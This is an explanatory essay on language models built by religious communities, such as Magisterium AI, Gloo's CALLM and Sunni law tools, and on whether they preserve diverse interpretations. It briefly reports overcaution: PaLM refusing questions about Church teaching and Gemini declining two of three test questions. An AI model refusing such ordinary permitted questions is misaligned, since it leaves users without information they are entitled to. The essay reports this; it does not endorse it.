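# Language models built by religious and cultural communities, and whether they keep interpretations diverse

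## What community-built language models are and why they might preserve diversity

Community-built language models are chatbots, search assistants and translation tools that religious and cultural communities make, or adapt from existing models, to work from their own texts. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a chatbot uses those predictions to write its answers. Catholics have Magisterium AI, Sunni Muslims have Ansari, readers of Jewish texts have Sefaria and Dicta, and Buddhists have Dharmamitra and BuddhaBot. Fanar, Jais and ALLaM work in Arabic, and Te Hiku Media works with Māori speech. Supporters hope these tools will give better answers than a general-purpose assistant. Some also hope they will preserve many ways of reading while a handful of companies supply the assistants most people use. That hope is hard to judge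 because people disagree within traditions as well as between them.

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law (madhhabs), the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of language models' Islamic knowledge, describes a "legitimate pluralism" among them, in which Sunnis recognise all four as equally valid though their rulings sometimes differ. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such difference, over whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Abu Hanifa and Malik held that the law does not prescribe it. The Prophet once prayed for Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away, but they considered this a privilege of the Prophet alone. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that the law does prescribe the prayer. They argued that two authentic hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said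 and did) establish it, and that anyone who claims a special privilege must give evidence for it.

Suppose an assistant replies that the prayer is prescribed, cites the two hadiths and explains how to perform it. A Shafi'i scholar would find nothing wrong with this answer, but a Hanafi reader would get another school's ruling without being told that there were others. The answer would also leave out the central point of the dispute, which is who has to prove what about the Prophet's privilege. Razeghi (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, calls this interpretive misplacement. It happens when readers take fluent output for settled meaning though nobody has stated the frame of interpretation, shown the defensible alternatives or pointed to the supporting passages.

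A source can give a verdict and still show readers the other views. The fatwa site IslamQA, for example, weighs three views on whether touching a woman breaks wudu (the washing before prayer), then names the one it considers most correct.

### Traditions, canons and two levels of diversity

An interpretive tradition, such as Islamic law or Talmud study, is a continuing practice of reading and arguing over shared texts. Razeghi, a computer scientist who draws on hermeneutics (the philosophy of interpretation), stresses that people come to a text with assumptions inherited from earlier readers, and that reading it may lead them to question those assumptions. A list of a tradition's conclusions therefore leaves out much of the tradition.

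A canon is the body of texts or recordings that a tradition treats as authoritative. The collection behind an AI tool can start to act as a canon, even if the tradition doesn't recognize it as one. According to a summary in Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025), the French political scientist François Mabille argues in *L'intelligence artificielle religieuse* (2025) that the training corpus of every religious AI is an "implicit canon", and that what its makers include and leave out shapes the AI's answers.

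Homogenization is a loss of variety in answers, measured across models, across users or over time. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the evidence and traces the loss to several causes. The training text over-represents dominant languages and cultures. Predicting the next word favours likely continuations over rare ones. Later training on human ratings makes assistants more helpful but also reduces variety of style and expression. People then adopt the models' phrasing and framing, and some of what they write becomes training text. In one study the paper covers, Indian participants who wrote about topics such as food with a model's help produced essays closer to those of Americans, with fewer references to local ritual and symbols. The studies mostly concern essays, opinions and brainstorming, so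 applying their findings to legal or scriptural interpretation is an inference. According to Grimmett's March 2026 report for the University of Southern California, the version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* is an opinion paper.

Whether a model should always give the same answer depends on the question. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) separates questions with one verifiably correct answer (the largest Spanish-speaking country) from questions with many (any Spanish-speaking country). Questions about the funeral prayer can be of either kind. "What do the Hanafis hold?" has one right answer, so a model that varied its reply would be unreliable. But if the question is "What is the ruling?", there is more than one right answer, and a model that always gave the same one would leave out the others. The paper also distinguishes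 sameness among one model's repeated answers from sameness across different models, and a tool can have either problem. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) adds that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, so the people concerned have to say which differences count. For example, an editor would see variety in ten differently worded paragraphs that give the same ruling, but a jurist would consider them identical.

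Diversity between traditions is how much the answers differ from one tradition's tools to another's. Diversity within a tradition is how much a tool's answers show of that tradition's own schools, minorities and disputes. Either can exist without the other. A Catholic tool and a Sunni tool might give different answers to almost every question while each presented its own tradition as unanimous. A general-purpose assistant that described all four Sunni schools of law would show more of the variety within Sunni law than a Sunni tool that gave a single ruling on every question.

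Scholars also disagree within schools. The Shafi'i answer *re non mahram skin contact* gives the school's most relied-upon opinion, that touching an unrelated member of the opposite sex breaks ablution. In *Pandangan Mazhab Fiqh dalam Kes Batal Wuduk*, Ab. Ghani (2008) found that a minority of the school sided with the preferred Maliki and Hanbali view that contact without desire leaves ablution intact. Ab. Ghani judged this view the soundest. A tool that gave only one ruling per school would include all four schools but leave out the Shafi'i minority.

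### Five ways to build a tool

Community control means power over the texts, the instructions, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the terms of use. A community can have any of these powers without the others. Almost every tool starts from a pretrained model, called a base model, usually from an outside company. There are five common ways to make a tool for one tradition, and each costs more than the one before and, roughly, lets the community decide more.

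The cheapest way for a community to adapt a language model is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. In the stricter of the prompts that Atif and colleagues wrote for an experiment, the model takes the role of an Islamic scholar who answers according to a named school. It must give that school's ruling, may mention a disagreement only if it lies within the school, and must leave out proofs from the Quran or the Prophet's example. A few lines thus determine which disputes a reader can see. The community decides the role, the rules and the scope, but it inherits what the model has learned about a school such as the Hanafi, including any errors, and the model's habits in whatever the instructions don't cover.

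In retrieval, the builders split a chosen collection of documents into passages and index them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input before it writes an answer. The community decides which works to include, in which editions and translations, and how the search ranks them. A library of Hanafi manuals would push the funeral answer towards "not prescribed" without any instruction to that effect. But the community inherits the model's way of turning passages into an answer, which includes how much weight each passage gets, whether two opposed opinions are merged into a bland compromise, and what fills the gap when the search finds nothing useful. Atif and colleagues note that models can still invent content even when they are given retrieved text.

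Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The community writes or commissions a comparatively small set of example questions with good answers, and further training adjusts the model's weights until its replies resemble those answers. This requires either an open-weight model, whose weights the community can download, or a supplier that offers fine-tuning as a service. The community decides how long a good answer is, whether it names the schools, and when it refers the reader to a scholar. The model still inherits facts and associations from pretraining. Sourati and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Lin and others, suggest that fine-tuning shifts surface patterns of wording while the pretraining data continue to anchor the output.

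Continued pretraining trains the base model further on next-word prediction, the same process that produced it, using a large body of text that the community selects. It acts on the same statistics to which Sourati and colleagues attribute the anchoring, so there is more reason to expect it than fine-tuning to alter the defaults, meaning the answers and viewpoints a model gives when the user has not specified one. The community also decides how much general material to mix in. The Quran has 6,236 verses, a tiny amount of text by the standards of model training, so builders have to add commentaries, sermons, newspapers and web pages, and each addition is an interpretive decision. The community still inherits the base model's design and whatever earlier learning the new text does not displace, and nobody can tell from the weights how much of that learning remains.

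A model trained from scratch starts with no earlier learning. Its builders choose every document and inherit only published methods and software, and the slant of any general text they need to have enough training data. Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that this route is permanently closed to minorities, because a foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most minority languages and cultures have. Their argument is persuasive for a diocese or a small language board that wants a large general model, but less so for a wealthy state or for a small model with one narrow job.

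Builders often combine methods, such as adding a system prompt and retrieval to a fine-tuned model. More expensive methods also don't always give a community more control. A community that fine-tunes a company's model through an interface may lose the result when the company retires that model. One that downloads an open-weight model and only writes a prompt for it can keep the model unchanged as long as it has a machine to run it.

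### The counterweight argument

Several strands of research support building such tools. *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a study of cultural heritage design in virtual reality, reports a growing argument for models that learn from the knowledge of one specific community in place of a universal standard model. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of reasoning in Islamic law, concludes that only community-driven work on specialised models, evaluation and rules for deployment can make legal AI serve Muslims' spiritual needs. Its main worry is error, though, and a tool could become more accurate without becoming any more plural. The case for the tools as a counterweight to homogenization needs further steps:

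1. Communities choose the texts and rules from which their tools answer.
2. Different communities choose differently, because their canons and their ways of arguing differ.
3. Users can choose among the tools.
4. So a variety of interpretations survives, even if the general-purpose assistants converge.

A formal model lends the argument some support. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly adjust to an AI intermediary. Whether the writers converge on one norm or settle at separate points depends on whether the intermediary is shared or personalised, and on whether their writing feeds back into it. Community-specific tools would presumably fall somewhere between a shared intermediary and a personal one. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Hakka language, also raises the possibility that AI assistance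 could increase the amount of minority-language writing without much narrowing its variation, but does not report this as a finding.

The first steps of this argument are hard to dispute. It is less certain that users can choose between tools, because they have to know the tools exist and someone has to keep funding them. Even if many tools are available, the conclusion depends on two assumptions that critics question. Different choices of text and rules must produce different answers, and whoever makes those choices must fairly represent the disagreements in the community.

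### Shared base models and official readings

Abiri and Towfigh, both legal scholars, make the fullest case for doubting that communities can preserve diversity while sharing a base model. They argue that internet text carries the assumptions of the global majority, and that training compresses this text into billions of parameters from which nobody can isolate or remove a particular influence. They add that instructions and tuning change what the model produces but leave its foundation intact. A minority school can choose its library books, but in their view, if it adopts an AI-assisted curriculum, it imports a framework that defaults to secular Western reasoning. If they are right, ten communities using different prompts on the same base model would get answers that cite different scriptures but weigh reasons in much the same way. Switching suppliers would not help much if the base models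 resemble one another.

They probably overstate the case when a text settles the question. Giving a model a Hanafi manual, or even just the word "Hanafi", can change its ruling on the funeral prayer from yes to no. The model's defaults have more influence where the canon or the instructions don't cover something. There they can affect which considerations an answer raises, how certain it sounds, and what it treats as needing justification. Tools might therefore give quite varied rulings while reasoning in nearly identical ways, so a fair test has to compare both the rulings and the reasoning.

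Mabille worries that a community's own authorities could use a model to narrow interpretation. According to Religion Watch's summary, one pitfall he identifies is doctrinal rigidification, in which a tool imposes a single framework and so restricts the range of interpretation, especially when a state sponsors it. His example is Turkey's Diyanet AI, which he sees as a way to standardise doctrine. Each such model works as a "digital council", with doctrinal decisions made on servers instead of in synods. Interpretation can also narrow without anyone intending it. Sourati and colleagues report that when researchers prompt a model to answer as a member of some group, the answers often capture only the group's average opinion, and sometimes an outsider's stereotype of it. A builder who asks a model for "the Shafi'i view", aiming only for accuracy, may therefore get answers that omit minority opinions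 within the school.

Religious institutions standardised doctrine through catechisms, official fatwas and approved textbooks long before chatbots, and an official tool that repeats official teaching is working as intended. The harm depends on whether users can tell that interpretations have been selected. Razeghi proposes three conditions that suit this case: users can see which tradition, corpus and commitments frame the answers and which plausible alternatives are missing; they can switch to another school or theology and compare the answers; and they can take an objection to an identifiable person with the power to change that frame. A strictly Hanafi tool could meet all three, but one that presented the Hanafi ruling as "the Islamic ruling" would fail the first, even if it stated Hanafi law accurately.

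The remedies for these two problems conflict. A community escapes a shared model's defaults by controlling more of the training, which usually requires a rich or official sponsor. That sponsor then decides which of the tradition's interpretations are trained into the weights, and members cannot inspect the weights as they could a published prompt or a list of documents.

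## Magisterium AI: Catholic documents on general-purpose models

Magisterium AI is a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism from a library of Church documents. Longbeard, a for-profit company run by the Canadian Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in July 2023. The name is the Catholic term for the Church's teaching authority, which belongs to the pope and the bishops. Longbeard has no share in that authority, and Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* notes that the Vatican has not formally approved the tool. The community controls it only in a loose sense, because the texts are chosen and arranged by a company of committed Catholics with good contacts in Rome, not by the Church officials who decide what counts as teaching.

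Longbeard began as a web design business for Catholic organisations. Sanders turned to chatbots when he learned that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions and getting unsourced and sometimes invented answers. He recalled in *What is Catholic AI?*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the launch was only meant to bring in more testers. News coverage brought so many visitors that the service crashed. It came back after a priest who advised the company asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for more computing capacity.

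### From question to answer

At a conference in Rome in April 2024, Sanders asked the tool what the Church says about Islam. According to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024), the reply opened with the Church's esteem for Muslims, went into more detail and linked to six official documents. The tool searches Longbeard's library and gives the passages it finds to a general-purpose model, which writes the reply. Sanders says the model also always receives documents on the points of doctrine where a mistake would do the most damage. Users can follow the links to check the reply. Longbeard has also written small programs for questions the model cannot answer reliably, such as which readings belong to today's Mass.

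Longbeard keeps these documents outside the model, although press accounts often say it trained the model on them. According to Sanders, the company tried fine-tuning but gave it up because the results were unreliable on unusual questions. Keeping the documents separate lets the company add or withdraw one at any time, but the model has to supply whatever they don't cover.

Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, found an example of this. Under canon law, a bishop performs ordinations, yet between 1400 and 1489 three popes allowed particular abbots, who were priests but not bishops, to ordain their monks. Ang asked the tool who can ordain, and its answer attributed these exceptions to the needs of monastic communities. Ang, who works at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, thought this explanation plausible, but the answer gave no source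 for it and cited only the Code of Canon Law. The explanation presumably came from the base model.

The collection began with about 600 documents, according to Sanders, including the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law. Within three weeks, users were describing their own lives and asking what the Church would tell them. The early system applied general principles to particular cases so unreliably that Longbeard considered shutting it down. Longbeard instead added papal homilies and audience addresses, in which popes have long applied doctrine to ordinary life. Sanders says this made a huge difference.

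Catholic News Service counted more than 5,700 official documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy in Magisterium AI's collection by April 2024. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* gave a total of 27,000 in July 2025, and Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* gave over 32,000 in spring 2026. These totals are a poor guide to breadth because a document may be a ten-minute address or a multivolume work. The later figures also don't separate official teaching from scholarship.

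All the usage figures come from Longbeard. According to its growth report, which Ang summarises, 510,173 people had used the tool at least once by 28 April 2025. Of these, 25,973 had registered and 353 were paying for the full version. Users had sent about 2.06 million prompts, or roughly four each, and around seven in ten used English. In July 2025 the company claimed up to 100,000 monthly users. By spring 2026 Sanders claimed to have reached millions of people in 190 countries, according to Forbes' *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a*, the Croatian version of the same article. Others reach the tool through the prayer app Hallow, one of Longbeard's customers.

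### Is it a wrapper?

Developers call an app a "wrapper" if it adds little more than a prompt and an attractive interface to another company's model. Sanders makes this criticism of some other religious apps in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, saying their makers attach a prompt to a model and release the result without testing it on a wide range of questions. New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, an essay attacking Catholic chatbots, makes a similar criticism of Sanders's own product, describing it as a bigger company's model that Longbeard licenses and modifies to produce approved content.

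Magisterium AI runs on general-purpose models built by other companies. Longbeard started with OpenAI, tried Google's PaLM, moved to Anthropic's Claude and then used Google's Gemini. In November 2025 Sanders said the tool was running on an open-source model he called "OSS", probably OpenAI's gpt-oss, through the hosting company Groq. A few months later Forbes reported that it relied on Gemini and GPT models. Longbeard may have switched again or combined several models. Sanders had said he would change "in a heartbeat" if another model did much better on the company's tests.

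Longbeard adds everything around the model: the digitised library, the search, the lookup programs, and in-house tests that help it choose a base model. The library would be much harder for a rival to copy than the prompt. Longbeard controls the texts and the instructions, while suppliers control most of the rest. The suppliers' control can matter a good deal, because a Catholic library is of little use if the model won't discuss it. Sanders says Longbeard had to abandon PaLM because it refused to answer certain questions about Church teaching. Gemini also declined to answer two of the three questions that Ang put to it in January 2025.

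Sanders himself told The Cognitive Revolution that a model pretrained by one of these companies can never be truly aligned with Church teaching. By that standard, Magisterium AI is still a wrapper, though a far more careful one than the apps he criticises.

### Ephrem

Longbeard is trying to end this dependence with Ephrem, a small language model that it is training from scratch with an undisclosed partner. The second version has 3 billion parameters. In November 2025 Longbeard had not released any version and was preparing a third training run, which Sanders hoped to finish by the end of the year. Longbeard once promised Ephrem for 2026 on its homepage. In June 2026, ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) gave the launch date as 2027, as did Forbes.

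The training data centers on the Catholic library, but a model also needs much other text to learn to reason and to work in many languages. Longbeard filters this outside text heavily, which keeps training cheap but weakens the model's command of languages. Sanders spoke of settling for perhaps six languages instead of twenty. Further training is then supposed to make the model take its views from the Catholic texts and use the rest only for skills such as understanding Korean. Sanders called this "a messy process" and said the company had not yet done it effectively. He also said that Ephrem 2 scored 50% better than its nearest competitor on fidelity to Church teaching, but that was on Longbeard's own tests.

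In a London lecture in December 2025, Sanders (2025) described how Ephrem, once finished, would run on a family's own computer and pass difficult questions to a large commercial model, after removing anything that identifies the user. Ephrem would then compare the reply with the Catholic library and flag any conflict. If the reply described suffering as meaningless, for example, Ephrem would add that in Catholic teaching suffering can be redemptive. This could keep a Catholic view distinct from a secular one, but it requires a Catholic answer for comparison, and Catholics hold more than one view on some questions.

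### Which documents count

Longbeard's staff decide what enters the library. Users can suggest documents, and the company looks for books on subjects where users' feedback reveals gaps. Ang asks who is competent to make these choices but does not answer, and Longbeard does not appear to have published any rules for them. The owner of a text may also have little to do with how readers find it. The Catholic Herald (2026) announced that it would keep full ownership of its 137-year archive while Vulgate, Longbeard's digitising platform, structures and indexes it.

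Longbeard gave Ang feedback from over 350 users. One wanted the tool to search only formal teaching, such as encyclicals and council documents, and to ignore remarks that popes make to journalists on aeroplanes. Ang disagrees, arguing that the authority of a statement depends on what the pope teaches and intends, so a pope could in principle define a doctrine at an in-flight press conference. Official teaching also leaves many questions unanswered. For example, the Church has never needed to rule on what "fire" symbolises in Matthew 3:11. In more than 6% of the comments, users complained that official documents alone were not enough.

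Ang also explains how Catholic theology grades teachings by how strictly they bind. The highest are infallible: solemn definitions by a pope or council, and doctrines that the pope and the world's bishops agree must be held definitively. Most ordinary papal teaching is less binding. Catholics owe it what canon law calls a religious submission of intellect and will, but not the assent of faith. Approvals rank lower still when they only certify that a text contains no error, as with accounts of private revelations. Theological opinions are not binding, even popular ones such as limbo, the medieval idea about where unbaptised infants go after death.

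A search program that looks only for similar wording does not account for these grades. Over 4% of the comments asked for a tool that could tell documents apart, and Ang proposes three priorities. The first is recency, so that the 1983 Code of Canon Law outranks the 1917 one. The second is authority, because an older author may matter more than a newer one. The third is form, or whether an old phrasing still conveys the point. Longbeard does not appear to have disclosed how its system ranks documents.

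### Changes, schools and Eastern churches

The few published examples suggest that the tool handles changes in teaching unevenly. In April 2024 Catholic News Service asked Sanders about an answer in which the tool had said a priest could not bless people in a same-sex relationship, although the Vatican had recently allowed priests to judge when such a blessing might be appropriate. Sanders replied that not every answer would be perfect and that users should ask a human being when one seemed wrong. Ang reports the opposite problem a year later. The tool cited *Fiducia Supplicans*, the declaration containing the new guidance, in answers about blessings even when instructed not to, so a reader could not easily get the earlier teaching on its own.

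Another correction hid some history. Soon after the launch, a user complained about the tool's answer on why women cannot be ordained. It had cited a passage in the *Summa Theologiae* where the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas says that women are in a "state of subjection". Longbeard fixed this, and by May 2025 the answer relied on the Catechism and a letter of John Paul II. The new answer states current teaching better, but a student who reads it won't learn that theologians once defended the same rule with an argument that the Church would now be embarrassed to use.

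The tool does better when the question describes the change. Aquinas thought it praiseworthy to kill a dangerous offender for the common good, while the present Catechism calls the death penalty inadmissible. Ang asked how to reconcile the two. The tool's answer was that doctrine had developed, with a deeper sense of human dignity and new ways of protecting the public. Truthly, another Catholic app, and ChatGPT gave similar answers.

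The closest thing to an outside evaluation of Magisterium AI is Ang's test of three questions, on the death penalty, other religions and ordination. He rated its answer the best or tied for best each time. But he judged the answers himself, without a scoring scheme, and Longbeard had given him confidential documents for his research. He also supplied the conflicting texts in all three questions, and in two he asked how to reconcile them. His test therefore cannot show whether users who didn't know about a disagreement would learn of it from Magisterium AI. No independent, systematic test of its answers appears to exist.

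Nobody seems to have published a test on disputes between theological schools either. One such dispute began in the sixteenth century, when Dominicans and Jesuits argued over how God's grace works with human free will. In 1607 Pope Paul V ended the hearings without choosing a side and let both orders go on teaching their own view. The official record therefore contains no ruling for either side, and the arguments are in the theologians' books. A reader's understanding of the dispute would depend on the scholarly works in Longbeard's library and how the software ranked them. Ang's priority of authority could make it harder to represent the schools evenly. He argues that academic work must often put Aquinas, a Dominican, ahead of "arguably lesser" figures, including the Franciscan William of Ockham.

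The Eastern Catholic churches accept the pope but have their own liturgies, theological traditions and code of canon law. Longbeard has worked with the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome to digitise its library, the largest on Eastern Christianity. In April 2025 the tool's interface was available in Ukrainian and Malayalam, which many Eastern Catholics speak, but not in Arabic. These are real efforts to broaden the tool's coverage, but its search may still miss the Eastern texts. For example, the Latin Church does not normally ordain married men as priests, but many Eastern Catholic churches do. If someone asks whether a married man can become a priest and Latin texts dominate the search results, the answer may present the Latin rule as the rule for all Catholic churches.

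### How an official corpus can narrow a tradition

Sanders, by contrast, called the Church's texts "Radically Consistent" in his London lecture and said that they do not contradict one another. He thinks this lets a small model learn from them efficiently. He told The Cognitive Revolution that one could derive something like a mathematical policy from Church teaching and check every answer against it. Longbeard was also building an automated judge to score all the tool's answers.

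An official corpus could narrow a tradition without anyone intending to suppress a view. The library holds more of the positions that prevailed than of those that lost, and ranking by date and authority moves the losing positions further down. The model then smoothly reconciles whatever passages it receives. If its builders also assume that the sources never conflict, their automated judge may mark an accurate report of an open dispute as an error. Mabille worried about doctrinal rigidity under state sponsorship, but a private company's quality control could have the same effect.

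The Church's own texts are hard to read as simply a single, unchanging teaching. The Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty has an old and a revised version, and a 2007 Vatican document offers hope that unbaptised infants are saved, whereas many medieval theologians taught that they went to limbo. Catholics can answer that these are developments of one teaching, but readers can only see a development if the tool shows them both stages.

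In Longbeard's defence, Catholicism has an office that settles questions of doctrine, which Sunni Islam does not. Someone who asks what the Church teaches about the Eucharist usually wants the official answer, and a tool that offered four schools of opinion would serve them badly. An answer does harm when it treats a question the Church has left open as settled, or makes a teaching sound more binding than it is. If Longbeard attached the grades that Ang describes to the documents and had the model report them, readers could see which questions are open and how binding each teaching is.

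Ang wants the library to grow, but he argues that a Catholic AI needs much more than documents. He asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's Ascension and got seven paragraphs that cited good official sources but were vague. The website Catholic Answers answered the question in two paragraphs, using a passage from the Letter to the Hebrews. He concludes from cases like this that such a system needs a deep understanding of Scripture, of how people have interpreted it, and of theology as a single discipline. He thinks it also needs broad knowledge of the history of ideas and art, and a feel for how religious language changes.

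Ang leaves the developers to work out how to give a model all this. Some of it may already come from the general-purpose model, the part of the system that Sanders most wants to replace. The tool's advice on whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones* impressed Ang, and general-purpose models learn about such things from ordinary internet text. A small model trained mainly on Catholic books might be more faithful to doctrine but have much less information about the culture in which people try to apply it.

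### The librarian defence

Other critics object to getting religious answers from a machine at all, however good its sources are. The Washington Post reports the complaint that AI spoils the "wrestling match of meaning-making" that believers go through, alone or with others. Anushka (2026) raises a similar concern in *The Pope and Catholic priests keep giving terrifying warnings about AI*. The rector of the Venerable English College in Rome told her that need and vulnerability are part of how Christians learn to love, and she suggests that chatbots exist to remove this kind of friction. New Polity objects that Catholics pass on the faith as witnesses who are accountable for what they say, whereas nobody is accountable for a chatbot's answer, even when it is correct.

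Sanders replies that the tool is a library. According to Catholic Stand's summary of his response, people who ask it questions want access to the sources, as a scholar does when using a card catalogue, and aren't seeking communion with the software. On this account, they encounter truth afterwards, in prayer, conversation or community. Sanders prefers to compare the tool to a librarian and doesn't want it to sound like a priest.

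The comparison to a librarian fits when a user follows the links and reads the encyclicals. It fits less well when the user stops at the answer, because a librarian leaves the reader to work out how the books relate to each other. Magisterium AI does much of that work itself, including selecting the passages that matter and resolving any tension between them. Sanders's own best story about the tool also involves more than finding documents. In his lecture, he described a young Brazilian developer who set out to challenge Catholic teaching, had many long conversations with the system, and decided to become a Catholic. The developer certainly wrestled with the teaching, but did much of that in conversation with the chatbot.

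The comparison will fit Ephrem even less well. Sanders wants it to recommend prayers, habits and virtues, like a "saint in your pocket". According to Forbes, this phrase worried members of Longbeard's board, who thought that an overly human manner could confuse people about what AI can offer. Michael Baggot, a priest on the board, says Ephrem will encourage users to talk to their own priest when it lacks the context to answer a complex spiritual question well.

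## Evangelical models and the benchmarks that faith groups write

Protestants have no equivalent of the Catholic teaching office, so a company that builds a "Christian" model for all of them must decide for itself what Christians hold in common. Gloo, a technology company in Boulder, Colorado, has offered such a model since 2024. Gloo and other religious groups also test the general-purpose models that most people use and press the developers to change them.

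### Gloo and its Christian-aligned model

Gloo, founded in 2013, sells software to churches, including a service for texting congregations. It went public in November 2025 and raised $73 million, according to Renaissance Capital, so its owners are investors rather than churches. One investor, Jesus Fund, held 12% of the company's Class A shares that month, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Jesus Fund*.

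Gloo (2024) released an early version of CALLM, its Christian-aligned large language model, at a hackathon in Boulder, together with Data Engine, a tool for publishers who want to reach people through AI. MissionsBox interviewed Gloo staff for *Christian-Aligned Large Language Model Builds Trust in Christian AI* and reported that Christian publishers were partnering with the company to supply material. Gloo does not appear to have published a list of these publishers, so outsiders cannot tell which churches' books inform the model's answers.

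Gloo doesn't seem to have disclosed CALLM's base model either. Through a related initiative called Gloo Open, the company copies open-weight models from Meta and Mistral onto its own servers and trains them further towards values the customer specifies. Its newer product for developers, Gloo AI Studio, relies more on outside suppliers. Gloo's *Values-Aligned AI Tools for Builders* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside open ones, and customers can add retrieval from their own documents. Scott Beck, the chief executive, wants Gloo to be more independent of such suppliers. According to Fudzilla, he told the Financial Times that the big companies' software was still wrong about Bible verses 15% of the time, and that Gloo was building foundation models on biblical texts and sermons.

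Gloo leaves its customers to handle much of the disagreement between denominations. A Lutheran church could load its own catechism into Data Engine and get Lutheran answers, and Gloo lists "doctrinally-aligned content adaptation" among the uses of AI Studio. This gives a church control over texts and instructions without the cost of building its own model. But many users will use an app whose developer specified only "Christian", and Gloo does not appear to have published any rule for how its models should answer in those apps when churches disagree.

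### What a "Christian" setting has to decide

Suppose new parents ask a Christian assistant whether to baptise their baby. Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran, Anglican and Presbyterian churches would say yes. Baptists and most Pentecostals would tell them to wait until the child can profess faith. Baptists point out that people in the New Testament repent and believe before being baptised. Presbyterians reply that the apostles baptised whole households, and that baptism replaced circumcision, which Israelites performed on infants. Churches that baptise infants also disagree about what baptism does. Catholics and Lutherans hold that it brings new birth, while Presbyterians usually call it a sign and seal of God's covenant.

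The assistant could recommend baptizing a baby or recommend waiting, and either answer would contradict the teaching of many large churches. If it describes both positions, someone still has to choose which churches to include and whether church tradition counts as a reason alongside Scripture, as Catholics and Orthodox Christians believe. A tool that relies only on the Bible therefore follows a Protestant method, whatever it says about infant baptism. The assistant could ask which church the parents belong to, but some parents are still looking for one.

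Even the wording of a question can favour one church's doctrine. An adult who was baptised as a baby and wants to join a Baptist church may ask whether to be baptised again. Many Baptists would call this a first baptism, because they don't count the earlier ceremony as one, while Catholics hold that nobody can be baptised twice. A library supplied mostly by Baptist publishers would probably bias the answers toward the Baptist view.

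### Counting mentions of religion

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI brings together researchers from four universities with religious roots: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Its AllFaith benchmark does not test doctrine. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) examined only whether models mention religion when people ask for everyday ethical advice. Tests of Islamic law, by contrast, test models' knowledge of the rulings.

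Most of the questions came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the consortium's members contributed others. The questions avoid religious words. Typical ones ask how to save a marriage after infidelity, or whether friends may lie to each other. The researchers then surveyed 1,125 American adults, who each rated ten questions from a pool of 343 by how much they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The final benchmark consists of the 150 questions with the widest gap between these expectations and the models' behaviour.

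Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models the 150 questions, with no system prompt. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the answers and gave full credit for any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, or roughly one mention in every twelve answers. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 was a clear exception.

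This shows that the models seldom bring up religion unprompted, but the size of the gap means less than it seems to because the researchers chose questions where the gap was wide. Across the full pool, the typical human rating was about 3 out of 5, meaning that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone might expect a neighbour to mention prayer without expecting it of a chatbot.

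Two of the paper's examples are doubtful. GPT-5.4 received a zero for its advice to a user who had made many mistakes in the past year, even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. Another reply gave the age of the universe as about 13.8 billion years, and the paper faults it for leaving out creation narratives. That question has one verifiable answer, so a model has good reason to give only that answer. The paper is also inconsistent about where the omissions are worst. Its abstract says that models neglect religion most in practical matters such as grief, but its results section gives grief a higher score than meaning or personal ethics.

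For diversity, the scoring rule is a bigger problem than these inconsistencies. A company could get a perfect score by ending every answer with a suggestion to pray or to see a pastor, rabbi or imam. Every answer would then mention religion in the same way, without showing how a rabbi's advice would differ from an imam's. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of whether AI advice upholds the user's own faith, cites a Catholic case study in which models reduced distinct theological claims to general perspectives. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether religion is present, not how well the answer treats it, and suggest rubrics for particular traditions as a next step.

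### Advice on changing religion

Members of the consortium also tested whether models favour some conversions over others. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) wrote as a user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tried every move from one to another among 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, for a total of 182 cases. Twenty models produced 3,640 replies. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28.

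For each religion, the researchers took the average rating when the user wanted to join and subtracted the average when the user wanted to leave. A positive result means the models favour the religion. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism scored highest, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and "high-control" characteristics.

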